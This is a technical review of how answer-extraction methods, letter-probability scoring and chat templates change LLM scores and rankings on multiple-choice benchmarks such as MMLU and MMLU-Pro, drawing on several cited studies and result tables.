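*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) uses five case-insensitive patterns to extract the answer letter. The first matches "answer", then spaces or colons, then any letter, so it returns the "i" of "is" from both "answer is: C" and "the answer is C". The third pattern is meant to handle "the answer is C", but the first matches it before the third is tried. This error probably did little harm, because the study used the patterns only when a language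 model hadn't already supplied an answer.

### Answers that patterns misread

Some forms of response often cause problems for answer extraction. The examples below answer the question from the first section about which body cavity contains the pituitary gland. The options are A. Abdominal, B. Cranial, C. Pleural and D. Spinal, and B is correct.

| Form | Example | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|
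| Option text without a letter | "Answer: Cranial" | C, the first letter of "Cranial" |
| Boxed answer | "The answer is \boxed{B}." | nothing, if the rule expects the letter right after "is" |
| Self-correction | "The answer is A. No, the gland is in the skull. The answer is B." | A, if the rule takes the first match |
| Two answers | "The answer is B or D." | B, although the model didn't decide |
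| Letter and text that disagree | "Answer: C. Cranial" | C, although the text belongs to B |
| Letter used as a word | "The answer is B. A tumour there can affect sight." | A, if the rule takes the last capital |
| Rejected option | "B fits. It cannot be C." | C, if the rule takes the last capital |

The first row is the most misleading case. MMLU-Pro's second pattern doesn't check what comes after the letter, so it extracts C from "Answer: Cranial" and a correct answer is scored as wrong. If "Cranial" were the third option, the same mistake would earn the model a point.

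Several of these problems can occur in one response. In an example from Jo and colleagues, Alibaba's reasoning model Qwen3-32B put the text of an option in a LaTeX box instead of giving its letter. Strict-match found nothing. A broader pattern for phrases like "the correct answer is" took an answer from the model's chain of thought. A third rule returned the text in the box, which doesn't match a letter in the answer key. Last-extract returned C because the option's text contained the unit "C". Only flexible-extract got the right answer.

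Extraction can also fail on questions that ask for the exception. If a question asks which statement is not correct, a model may call three statements correct while it works through them, and a pattern that matches "correct" can pick up one of those. Some responses contain no final answer. In Jo and colleagues' study of five models, between 2.8% and 6.8% of responses reached the 4,096-token limit before the reasoning was finished, mainly because the model had started repeating itself.

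### Using another model to read the response

A language model can recognise "the prostate" or "the second one" as a choice, which no practical list of patterns can do reliably. One approach is to train a model for this task alone. *xFinder* (2024) introduced a family of such extractors, trained on a purpose-built dataset of questions, options and model responses. Given a question, its options and a response, an extractor returns either the chosen option or the tag "[No valid answer]". The smallest version, with about 500 million parameters, extracted 93.42% of answers correctly on material unlike its training data. Running a model of that size on every response takes little compute but is still far slower than matching patterns.

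Molfese and colleagues compared their patterns and an 8-billion-parameter xFinder with human readers on 1,000 responses to MMLU-Redux questions. Eight chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters wrote the responses. The figures below are Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, multiplied by 100, so complete agreement is 100.

| Prompt | Patterns and people | xFinder and people | Between people |
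|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to answer in a fixed form | 97.9 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| Five solved examples | 97.3 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| Question only | 90.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Chain of thought | 84.3 | 89.7 | 97.0 |

With a format instruction, patterns work almost as well as xFinder, the trained extractor, and both come close to the level of agreement between people. On free text, xFinder is clearly better than patterns but falls well short of human readers. A format instruction therefore improves extraction more than a better extractor does. However, with xFinder extracting the answers, the models scored 1.7 points lower with the format instruction than with the question alone, and 2.5 points lower in STEM subjects, where writing out the reasoning helps most. An instruction that applies only to the last line, like the one in EvalScope, should avoid most of this loss.

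xFinder's typical error is to return a letter when it should return none. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 responses in which the reasoning supports one option and the conclusion names another, and 1,000 that argue for several options. The larger xFinder tagged only 1.9% of the first set and 10.9% of the second as having no valid answer. The first figure is less damning than it looks. If a response argues for Europe and ends with "Answer: B. Africa", an examiner would normally mark B, and so would most harnesses. The second figure is a real weakness, because a response that endorses all four options hasn't chosen any of them.

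An extractor can also answer the question itself. In another test, Molfese and colleagues gave xFinder responses deliberately written to point to no single option. Depending on the wording, the larger version still returned a letter for 15% to 59% of them, and 68% to 75% of those letters were correct. Since the responses contained no answer, the extractor must have used its own knowledge. The smaller version returned a letter for 43% to 97% of the responses, but only 23% to 29% of those letters were correct, which is about what guessing would give. The larger extractor can therefore inflate a weak model's score, while the smaller one mostly adds noise.

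A general chat model can do the same job without special training. Wang and colleagues send each response to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and limit its reply to four tokens. They instruct it to return a letter only if the response clearly selects one option, by letter or in words, and to ignore letters in explanations of why other options are wrong. For a refusal, a request for clarification or a ranking of several letters, it should return "NONE". This method requires one extra request per response, with the full response as input. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* makes fewer requests by sending a response to its extractor, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, only when the patterns fail to find a letter. As a result, the extractor can't correct responses in which a pattern found the wrong letter.

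To check the method, a researcher on Wang and colleagues' team read 106 MMLU responses that the software had marked as wrong or unreadable, and disagreed with the extraction in one. The check left out responses marked correct, so it would have missed any case where GPT-4o mini turned a wrong answer into a right one. The result is good evidence that the method rarely denies a model credit for a right answer, but it can't show how often the method gives credit for a wrong one.

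That second risk is serious with small extractors. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) considered using a language model as the extractor but lacked the resources for a large enough one. Smaller models often worked out the correct answer themselves instead of reporting the one in the text, so the team went back to pattern matching.

Asking a second model which option a response selects is safer than asking it whether the response is right, because the selected letter can be checked against the answer key. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) first used a 14-billion-parameter model to judge whether answers to translated MMLU questions were correct. It accepted 66.0% of a sample, while human reviewers accepted 37.9%. About half of this gap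 arose because the reviewers rejected correct options with faulty explanations, but the model also accepted 55 responses that had selected a wrong option. The team then switched to comparing letters. Their prompt asked for the letter first and a short explanation after it, and a few simple patterns found a letter in 98.5% of 345,600 responses. On the sample, comparing letters agreed with the reviewers' verdict on the selected option 98.1% of the time, though the team settled the patterns after the reviewers had finished.

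### Asking the same model for a final letter

The evaluated model can also state its answer a second time. Jo and colleagues call their version Answer Regeneration. The harness gives the model the original prompt and its full response, adds "Answer:" and turns off the reasoning mode. It can then compare the probabilities of the four letters, as in ordinary letter scoring, but with the model's reasoning included in the prompt. This works even if the response contains boxed text or stops mid-sentence.

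The second call requires one more run per question, on an input that may be thousands of tokens long, but the model generates very little new text. When this method fails, the final letter typically differs from the answer the model had already written. Jo and colleagues acknowledge this, but when they read 300 responses on which the two methods disagreed, the second call matched their reading far more often than the patterns did.

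The second call doesn't have to go to the same model, but using a stronger one can raise the score. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, scored 68.8% on MMLU when it supplied its own final letters. When Qwen3-8B supplied the letters from the same reasoning texts, the score rose to 72.5%. Qwen3-8B may have read the texts more accurately, or it may have filled gaps in them with its own knowledge. Jo and colleagues find the scores broadly similar across models but still recommend using the evaluated model for both steps, which is sounder because the score is meant to measure that model.

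Belitsky and colleagues combine several of these methods on other multiple-choice tests, including ARC. They add the words "So the correct choice is" after the response and let the model write ten more tokens. The harness then searches the result with a series of 12 patterns. If they all fail, it looks for the exact text of one option and rejects matches near words such as "not" or "incorrect". It marks "both A and C" as wrong. If the answer is still unresolved, the harness removes the last few words, adds the same phrase again and blocks every token except the valid letters, so the model has to produce one.

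Forcing a letter requires generating only one more token, but it also requires control over the model's token probabilities. It always produces a letter, even if the response contains no answer. Adding the phrase "So the correct choice is" can have a similar effect, even before any tokens are blocked. In one example, Llama 3.2 1B was asked how the first windscreen wiper helped people. It concluded that drivers spent less time stopping and starting, which was not one of the options. After the phrase was added, it chose B, that the wiper kept people from driving too fast.

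Some forced letters are right by chance, so they can raise the score of a model that often fails to answer. Belitsky and colleagues therefore discard a result if the forced letters significantly raised its accuracy.

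## Why can letter probabilities and written answers disagree?

Letter scoring uses only the probabilities for the first token after the prompt, but the model's choice may not appear until hundreds of tokens later. The two methods agree when a response opens with the chosen letter, but chat models often open with something else.

### What the first position holds

The probability that a model ends up choosing option L adds up over every way its response could begin:

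```
P(final answer is L | x) = sum over first tokens t of  P(t | x) × P(final answer is L | x, t)
```

Letter scoring uses only P(t | x) for the four tokens A, B, C and D. Suppose a chat model gives "Sure" 90%, "The" 8%, A 1.2%, C 0.5%, B 0.2% and D 0.1%, and that after "Sure" it nearly always chooses C. Letter scoring selects A by comparing four tokens that together have only 2% of the probability, while the written answer is usually C. Even the 1.2% for A may not reflect a choice of option A, because "A" is also an English word. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a response that begins "A possible answer could be C".

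They also measured how often a chat model's most probable first token on MMLU is an option letter at all.

| Chat model | First token is a letter (%) | First token is the correct letter (%) | Letter scoring (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5 | 6.4 | 63.1 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7 | 8.9 | 76.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6 | 21.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9 | 61.7 | 68.9 |

The third column shows scores from greedy generation of a single token. These were within 2.5 points of letter scoring for the base models in Hugging Face's comparison, but the difference is 57 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Letter scoring still gave that model 63.1%, so the ranking of the four letters can carry a lot of information even when the model is unlikely to generate any of them as its first token.

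A model doesn't always give its answer letter at the position where the harness reads the letter probabilities. Gemma-2-9B scored only 33.9% by letter scoring, but 72.1% when Cappelletti and colleagues began its response with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". The same words added 5.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.2 for Qwen-2-7B. Adding them doesn't change what a model has learned, so most of Gemma's 38-point difference had to do with where the harness read the probabilities.

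The clearest test of this mechanism used models that also take images. Li, Qiu and Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*, added "Let me think step by step." to the end of each prompt and read the letter probabilities before the model had written anything. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 80.76% to 45.48%, and it selected A on 94% of questions, up from 52%. When they let the model write out its reasoning and then extracted the answer, it scored 75.24%, with the 215 extraction failures out of 4,241 questions counted as wrong.

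Li and colleagues trained a probe, a small linear classifier, to predict the right option from the model's internal state at the position where letter scoring had failed, and it reached 78.94% accuracy. This shows that the information was still present in the model, but not that the model would use it. The size of the effect varied a lot between models and tests. The added sentence lowered the same model's score by 54 points on a test of science diagrams and another model's score by 3 points on ScienceQA questions with images. On one test, it raised the score by 6 points.

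### How often the two answers differ

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) made the best-known comparison of letter probabilities and written answers on MMLU, using six chat models released in 2023. They gave no solved examples and told each model to select one option and "only give a single letter". For each question, they recorded the most probable letter at the first position of the response and also let the model write its response. A separate language model, trained for this purpose, matched each written response to an option.

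| Chat model | Answers differ (%) | Score by text (%) | Score by first token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |

The two methods disagree far more often than their scores suggest. Llama-2-7B-Chat's letter probabilities and written answers differed on half the questions, but its two scores are only 6 points apart. A question changes the gap only if exactly one of the two answers is right, and questions that favor one method partly offset those that favor the other. Mixtral's scores are almost equal, yet its two answers differed on about one question in eleven. Two methods that produce the same MMLU score may therefore differ on which questions a model can answer.

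Some mismatches occur because the model refuses to answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused all 895 Moral Scenarios questions, 6.4% of the test, apparently because the subject matter triggered its safety training. Its written answers therefore scored zero in that subject, while letter scoring still took the most probable letter for each question and gave credit when it was correct. This favoured letter scoring, but the text score was still higher overall.

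The mismatches of over 60% that people often cite from this paper come from survey questions about political and social opinions, where Llama-2-7B-Chat refused far more often. Irrelevant cues also easily shifted the letter probabilities on those questions. When the prompt contained a dummy example ending in "Answer: C", Llama-2-70B-Chat chose C about 85% of the time under letter scoring, while its written answers were spread much more evenly.

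The mismatch rate depends on both the model and the prompt. Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024), in *Beyond Probabilities*, ran a similar comparison on MMLU but ended the letter-scoring prompt with "The correct answer is". Llama-2-7B-Chat's letter then agreed with its written answer on 81.4% of questions, compared with 48.6% in the other study. Mistral-7B-Instruct's agreement was lower, at 39.2%, compared with 85% and 90% for the two versions above. Reading only one of these papers would therefore give the wrong idea of which model family is safe to test by letter scoring.

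Lyu and colleagues also tested base models, and in four of five pairs the base model's letter-probability answer matched its written answer less often than the chat version's did. For LLaMA-1-7B, agreement was 25.2%, no better than chance. This isn't evidence against letter scoring in particular, because a weak base model's written answers are themselves unreliable.

### Are written answers steadier?

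If the first position reflects cues such as a dummy example, answers taken from it should also change more when the options are reordered. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested this on four chat models in a follow-up, *Look at the Text*. They shuffled the options of each MMLU question several times and used entropy to measure how much the chosen content varied. An entropy of 0 means the model chose the same content every time, while an even split between two options gives 1.

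| Chat model | Answers differ (%) | Entropy by first token | Entropy by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 35.3 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 51.4 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-7B | 56.8 | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Written answers were clearly steadier than first-token answers for the three models with many mismatches, but no steadier for Mistral, whose responses usually begin with the letter. Gemma-7B also had the largest accuracy gap, scoring 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by written answer. The mismatches arose partly because Gemma mostly began its responses by repeating "Answer:" and the Llama 2 models always began with a space token, so the letter came one or two tokens after the position the harness read. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that reading the later token helped slightly, but the written answers remained steadier.

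Consistent answers aren't necessarily good, though, because a model that consistently refuses to answer also gets a perfect entropy score. On Moral Scenarios, all 895 of Llama-2-7B-Chat's written answers were refusals, so they showed no preference for any letter. Such refusals may account for some of Llama 2's advantage in the last column.

### What a chat template does to letter scoring

A chat template changes the position at which the letter is scored. In the original format, the letter comes right after "Answer:". With a template, "Answer:" ends the user's turn, and lm-evaluation-harness scores the letter after the marker that opens the model's turn, where a chat model has learned to start a reply. According to its *Chat Templates* documentation, the harness also drops the space it otherwise puts before the letter, so it scores a different token. By default it applies no template, according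 to its *Entry Points* page.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how much can go wrong by running one model, recorded as Qwen3-14B, on the same 1,000 MMLU questions in four configurations.

| Chat template | Solved examples | Method | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | none | generate-and-extract | 77.2 |
| yes | five | generate-and-extract | 75.2 |
| no | five | letter scoring | 75.8 |
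| yes | not given | letter scoring | 21.1 |

The first three scores are close enough that sampling noise could explain the differences. The fourth is below the 25% expected from random guessing, which could happen if the model's letter probabilities favour one option regardless of the question. For instance, always answering A scores 22.9% on the full test.

In a replication on other models, the gap between generate-and-extract and letter scoring with a template was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. If the replication used the 500 questions its plan specified, 1.6 points is eight questions. Verma did not isolate why the gaps differ so much, but lists untested possibilities: where each template puts the expected answer, how the tokeniser handles the letters, how well calibrated the letter probabilities are, and what the later training taught the model. The number of solved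 examples may also have differed between the third and fourth configurations, so the 55-point drop between them can't be attributed to the template alone.

A chat template doesn't have to ruin the score. vLLM's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct*, a results page from the developers of a program for running language models, lists 68.67% on MMLU for this model with a chat template and five solved examples. The harness presented the examples as earlier turns of the conversation, in which each of the model's replies was a single letter. After five such turns, another single letter is the natural reply. The score is almost the same as the 68.4% that Cappelletti and colleagues got from the same model without examples by starting its response for it, probably because both methods make a letter the expected next token.

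Letter scoring with examples as chat turns is still in use, and is the default for MMLU in *LFM2 Technical Report*. The harness it describes takes the most probable token, strips any spaces, and compares the probabilities of the four letters only if the result isn't one of them.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model normally opens its turn with a marker that begins its chain of thought, so the first position holds neither a letter nor a word like "Sure". This might be what happened to Qwen3-14B, which can reason this way, though Verma didn't test this explanation. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) reports a related problem with lm-evaluation-harness' chat format for MMLU-Pro. The format asks for step-by-step reasoning but gives Qwen models no way to put it between their reasoning markers.

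An evaluator can get past the marker by inserting an empty chain of thought and reading the next token, as *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) does to detect boilerplate replies. The letter probabilities then describe a real answer, but one given without reasoning. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted Qwen3 models before the first sentence of reasoning and after each one, and made them answer immediately. On about half of the four-option questions, the answer never changed. On the other half it changed at least once, so the two methods can disagree there even if the harness reads the probabilities at the right position. These disagreements arise because reasoning changed the model's answer, not because of measurement error.

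Some developers now choose the scoring method according to whether the model's reasoning is on or off. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) evaluates Google's Gemma 4 by log-probabilities when reasoning is off, and by the letter on a final "Answer:" line when it is on. The second method had no extraction failures. Both sets of scores are sound, but the difference between them reflects both the benefit of reasoning and the change of method.

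### Which is the model's real answer?

There is a strong case for scoring a base model by its letter probabilities, since the person running the test usually wants to know what the model has learned so far, not how it would respond to a user. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, says that evaluators commonly use log-probabilities during a model's first stage of training and written answers afterwards.

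For a chat model, behaviour towards users matters more. If Llama-2-7B-Chat refuses 895 questions, a user who asks them gets no answer, so zero is an accurate score for its behaviour. Zero would be a bad estimate of the model's moral knowledge, but the letters taken from those refusals are not obviously a better one. Written answers also tend to score higher. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), models averaged 39.9% on MMLU by log-probability and about 60% by generation.

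The argument that letter scoring separates knowledge from format-following is harder to defend for chat models. *TCMQA* (2026), a test of traditional Chinese medicine, relies on this argument. In a single run, it records the most probable letter at the first token and any letters that appear in the first 16 tokens of text, and it treats a gap between the two scores as a sign of formatting failure. That is reasonable if the model gives the right letter the highest probability but starts with an explanation and runs out of tokens. That explanation doesn't fit Gemma-7B, whose written answers were right far more often than its letters, or Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose internal state held answers that its letter probabilities didn't show. Letter probabilities are also a model output, and they can understate a model's knowledge as badly as a poor extraction rule can.

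## How much does the extraction rule change accuracy and rankings?

The choice of extraction rule can change an MMLU score by more than 25 points or not at all. The size of the change depends on how often a model's responses depart, even slightly, from the ending the rule is written to match. Models from different developers end their responses differently, so the same rule can lower one model's score by a quarter of the marks and leave another's unchanged.

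The cleanest test keeps the responses fixed and changes only the extraction rule. Verma had Qwen3-8B answer the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic word problems, once and then applied three rules to the same saved responses.

| Rule | Correct answers | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.4 |
| Number after the marker "####" | 1,159 | 87.9 |
| Phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equals sign, otherwise the last number | 720 | 54.6 |

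The most elaborate rule did worst because its patterns also matched intermediate steps in the working. It nearly always returned some number, so counting extraction failures would not have revealed the problem. Arithmetic is a hard case because every line of working contains numbers that could be mistaken for the answer, so the 36-point spread does not indicate how large the spread would be on MMLU.

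### Five reasoning models change places

Jo and colleagues compared five extraction rules on MMLU. They tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 32, 14 and 8 billion parameters, and two 8-billion-parameter models from DeepSeek, R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen3-8B. Two of the rules, strict-match and flexible-extract, came from lm-evaluation-harness. The researchers wrote broader versions of both, answer-is-correct and last-extract. The fifth rule, instructed-format, also adds a sentence to the prompt requesting the letter in a fixed form, so it changes the models' responses as well as how answers are extracted. They counted extraction failures as wrong answers.

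| Method | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| strict-match | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | R1-Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama-8B |
| flexible-extract | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
| answer-is-correct | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama-8B |
| second call to the model | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama-8B |

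Under answer-is-correct, R1-Qwen3-8B came second to last and R1-Llama-8B came last. The paper's text reverses these two places, but its tables give R1-Qwen3-8B 77.6% under this rule and R1-Llama-8B no more than 64.8% under any rule. With last-extract, Qwen3-14B came first, R1-Qwen3-8B beat R1-Llama-8B, and Qwen3-32B scored no higher than Qwen3-8B's 82.1%. With instructed-format, the Qwen3 models' results were unimpressive and R1-Llama-8B's were particularly poor.

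The smallest Qwen3 model ranked first under both of the harness's own rules, and the middle one ranked first under both of the broader rules. The largest ranked first only when Jo and colleagues prompted each model again for its final letter instead of searching the text, a method called Answer Regeneration in the section on extraction.

| Model | Best rule | Score with that rule (%) | Score with a second call (%) |
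|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | answer-is-correct | 82.1 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | answer-is-correct | 83.8 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | last-extract | 82.1 | 83.3 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | answer-is-correct | 77.6 | 80.7 |
| R1-Llama-8B | flexible-extract | 64.8 | 68.8 |

Qwen3-32B went from 1.7 points behind Qwen3-14B to 2.1 points ahead. Jo and colleagues take the new order as a sign that the method works, since larger models in a family usually score higher. That is weak support, because a flawed method could also produce the expected order. Their hand-read sample of 300 disagreements doesn't confirm the new order either, because it contained no responses from Qwen3-14B.

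Better evidence comes from another of their experiments, in which eight different models each supplied the final letters. Of the three Qwen3 models, Qwen3-32B's reasoning scored highest with all eight. Even Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model that could hardly have known the answers itself, got 86.3% using that reasoning. Most of the five extra points must therefore come from answers that were already in the text but that the patterns missed. Responses cut off by the token limit can't explain the gain, since they made up only 2.8% of Qwen3-32B's output.

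The extraction rule also affects how much reasoning seems to help. Qwen3-32B scored 78.4% with reasoning turned off and letter scoring. Reasoning added 3.7 points under the model's best extraction rule and 8.7 under the second call. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the gains were 8.1 points under its best rule and 9.3 under the second call. Reasoning therefore seems to help the larger model much less when answers are extracted with patterns, but the gains are similar with the second call.

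On MMLU-Pro, the differences were larger.

| Method | Qwen3-32B (%) | Qwen3-14B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) | R1-Qwen3-8B (%) | R1-Llama-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| strict-match | 15.3 | 13.0 | 15.7 | 10.9 | 6.8 |
| flexible-extract | 47.2 | 47.1 | 47.1 | 41.3 | 38.0 |
| instructed-format | 52.6 | 59.5 | 45.8 | 49.7 | 38.7 |
| last-extract | 66.8 | 63.4 | 62.0 | 45.3 | 42.2 |
| answer-is-correct | 68.4 | 65.2 | 64.2 | 53.5 | 37.6 |
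| the harness's own MMLU-Pro rule | 72.1 | 69.4 | 64.6 | 58.3 | 43.3 |
| second call to the model | 77.0 | 72.6 | 72.0 | 66.4 | 43.6 |

The team had developed the first five methods for ordinary MMLU, so the lowest scores partly result from applying a rule to a test it wasn't made for. The last two rows give a fairer comparison, and the second call still adds 0.3 to 8.1 points there.

The study shows that the extraction rule can reorder models whose scores are close. It doesn't establish how often this happens across the field, because all five models are open reasoning models and three belong to one family.

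### Finding an answer is only half the job

*BERT-as-a-Judge*, a much larger study, separates two things that can go wrong. It gave 15 tests to 36 chat models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters. It told the models to end with "Final answer: X", where X was the letter of the correct option. The harness used a pattern to capture what followed "Final answer:" and compared it with the answer key.

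The paper's appendix illustrates an extraction failure with a reading test, in which Llama 3 1B correctly explained an abbreviation but never wrote "Final answer:". A matching failure occurs when the pattern captures an answer that isn't identical to the key. In the appendix example, Falcon3 7B solved a geometry problem and wrote "Final answer:" followed by 45 in a LaTeX box. The key was 45, but the LaTeX formatting prevented a match.

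The way the prompt formats options probably causes some matching failures on multiple-choice questions, although the appendix gives no example. The prompt lists options in the form "B) Cranial". If a model repeats the whole option after "Final answer:", the harness compares "B) Cranial" with "B" and marks a correct answer wrong. Bold type around the letter could have the same effect.

To measure the scoring errors caused by pattern-based extraction, the researchers had Nvidia's Nemotron-Super-v1.5, a large language model, judge whether each response was correct by comparing it with the reference answer. These are some of the differences between the pattern-based MMLU scores and the scores from Nemotron's labels.

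| Model | Responses with no answer found (%) | Effect of extraction failures (points) | Effect of matching (points) | Total change (points) | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.2 | −0.1 | −44.8 | −44.9 | down 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.1 | 0.0 | −27.9 | −27.9 | down 19 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 94.1 | −24.6 | −2.9 | −27.4 | down 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.6 | −0.5 | −25.9 | −26.4 | down 9 |
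| Llama 3 3B | 21.8 | −11.7 | −6.2 | −17.9 | down 4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.9 | −0.7 | +0.1 | −0.6 | none |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.3 | −0.1 | +0.9 | +0.9 | up 7 |

The pattern found an answer in 99.9% of Qwen3-32B's responses, but the model still lost 27.9 points and fell 19 places. Gemma 3 4B's score barely changed, but it rose seven places because models above it fell. Results are similar for all six multiple-choice tests combined. Qwen3-32B lost 23.8 points, 23.3 of them from matching, and fell about 18 places, while Gemma 3 4B gained 0.3 points and rose about six.

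Larger models did not consistently lose less accuracy. Llama 3 70B lost almost nothing on MMLU, but within the Qwen3 family the losses grew from 3.1 points at 4 billion parameters to 7.8 at 8 billion, 21.6 at 14 billion and 27.9 at 32 billion. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was an exception, losing 19.3 points. Jo and colleagues, using different prompts and extraction rules, also found that pattern matching underestimated the accuracy of Qwen3-32B more than that of smaller Qwen3 models. The agreement between two separate teams makes a quirk of one script a less likely explanation for this model's large loss.

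A harness that reports extraction failures, where the pattern finds nothing, would have missed most of the extraction errors. On the multiple-choice tests, the researchers raised agreement with the reference labels from 88.8% to 90.5% by using a better method only for those failures, and to 97.7% by using it for every response.

### A small trained judge

The better method, which gives *BERT-as-a-Judge* its name, is a classifier with 210 million parameters. It takes the question, the response and the reference answer, and estimates the probability that the response is correct. On MMLU, its verdicts matched the reference labels 98.5% of the time, compared with 88.1% for the patterns. Judging a response takes about 0.2 seconds on a laptop processor, or roughly 47 minutes for all of MMLU.

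The 98.5% needs some discounting. The researchers trained the classifier on about a million of Nemotron's labels, so it has learned to imitate the same model that supplied the reference labels for the test. People don't always agree with Nemotron. Eleven human evaluators provided 3,212 judgements across all the tests, and on MMLU they agreed with its labels 96.4% of the time. The paper offers a formula for the correction, where p is this rate of agreement:

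```
agreement with people = (2p − 1) × agreement with labels + (1 − p)
```

With p = 0.964, the estimated agreement with people is about 95.0% for the classifier and 85.4% for the patterns. The formula assumes that Nemotron's mistakes are unrelated to whether a method agrees with Nemotron. That is doubtful for a classifier trained on those mistakes, but the gap between the two methods is too large for a violation of this assumption to explain all of it. Label errors could easily account for a smaller difference, such as Gemma 3 4B's gain of 0.9 points.

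The classifier also worked on data outside its training. It agreed with the labels 96.4% of the time on MMLU-Pro, compared with 88.7% for the patterns. Leaving whole model families out of the training data lowered its accuracy on their multiple-choice answers by at most 0.7 points. A version that wasn't given the question scored 97.3%, compared with 97.7% for the full version. This suggests that the classifier mostly compares the response with the reference and doesn't need to solve the problem itself, which was the weakness of some trained extractors.

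### Which method agrees best with human readers?

Molfese and colleagues compared the answers extracted by patterns and by xFinder, a trained extractor, with those extracted by people, under four kinds of prompt. Averaged over the prompts, agreement with people, measured as Cohen's kappa times 100, was 92.5 for the patterns, 95.3 for the larger xFinder and 95.2 for the smaller one. Agreement between people was 98.5.

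Letter scoring's agreement with the human readers averaged a kappa of 86.4, but only over three prompts, because it can't be used with a chain of thought. The patterns averaged 95.3 on the same three prompts, so letter scoring was further behind than in the overall averages. Its agreement also varied most with the prompt. It was 94.1 with an instruction to answer in a fixed form, 90.4 with five solved examples, and 74.7 with just the question and options. If the four letters are about equally common, a kappa of 74.7 means letter scoring matched the human readers on roughly 81% of responses.

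Yet the scores hardly show this. The table gives the mean accuracy of the eight models on the rechecked questions of MMLU-Redux.

| Prompt | Patterns (%) | Letter scoring (%) | xFinder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to answer in a fixed form | 57.7 | 57.7 | 57.9 |
| Five solved examples | 60.3 | 60.5 | 60.7 |
| Question only | 57.8 | 58.2 | 59.7 |
| Chain of thought | 57.6 | not possible | 60.3 |

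With the question-only prompt, letter scoring and xFinder differ by 1.5 points on average, although letter scoring gives a different answer from human readers on about one response in five. Many of the disagreements cancel out, as they did with the older chat models in the previous section.

Only models with similar scores changed order, and Qwen2.5-7B stayed first under every rule. With the question-only prompt, the patterns gave Phi-4-mini 68.0%, Llama 3.1 8B 67.3% and Phi-3.5-mini 67.2%. xFinder reversed that order, with Phi-3.5-mini at 70.2%, Llama 3.1 8B at 69.1% and Phi-4-mini at 68.6%. These shifts are much smaller than those in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, probably because Molfese and colleagues had tuned their 18 patterns on samples of the output they were going to score.

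Patterns and trained extractors tend to err in opposite directions. Patterns mostly miss valid answers, while xFinder tends to supply a letter where there is no valid answer. xFinder has more opportunities for this error with a chain of thought, where human readers found no valid answer in 29 of 250 responses, compared with 5 of 250 for the fixed-form instruction. The models' true average accuracy with a chain of thought therefore probably lies between the 57.6% measured with patterns and the 60.3% measured with xFinder.

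### A fixed format or free reasoning?

Whether a strict format seems to lower a model's accuracy depends on the extraction rule. When patterns extracted the answers, average accuracy was between 57.6% and 57.8% with a fixed form, with the question alone and with a chain of thought. When xFinder extracted them, writing freely raised average accuracy by about two points. The patterns missed this gain because they failed more often to extract answers from the longer responses.

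The extraction rule can even change whether chain-of-thought reasoning appears to help or harm an individual model. When Molfese and colleagues added a chain of thought to the question-only prompt, Mistral 7B's score fell from 55.2% to 53.0% using the patterns but rose from 57.1% to 58.0% using xFinder.

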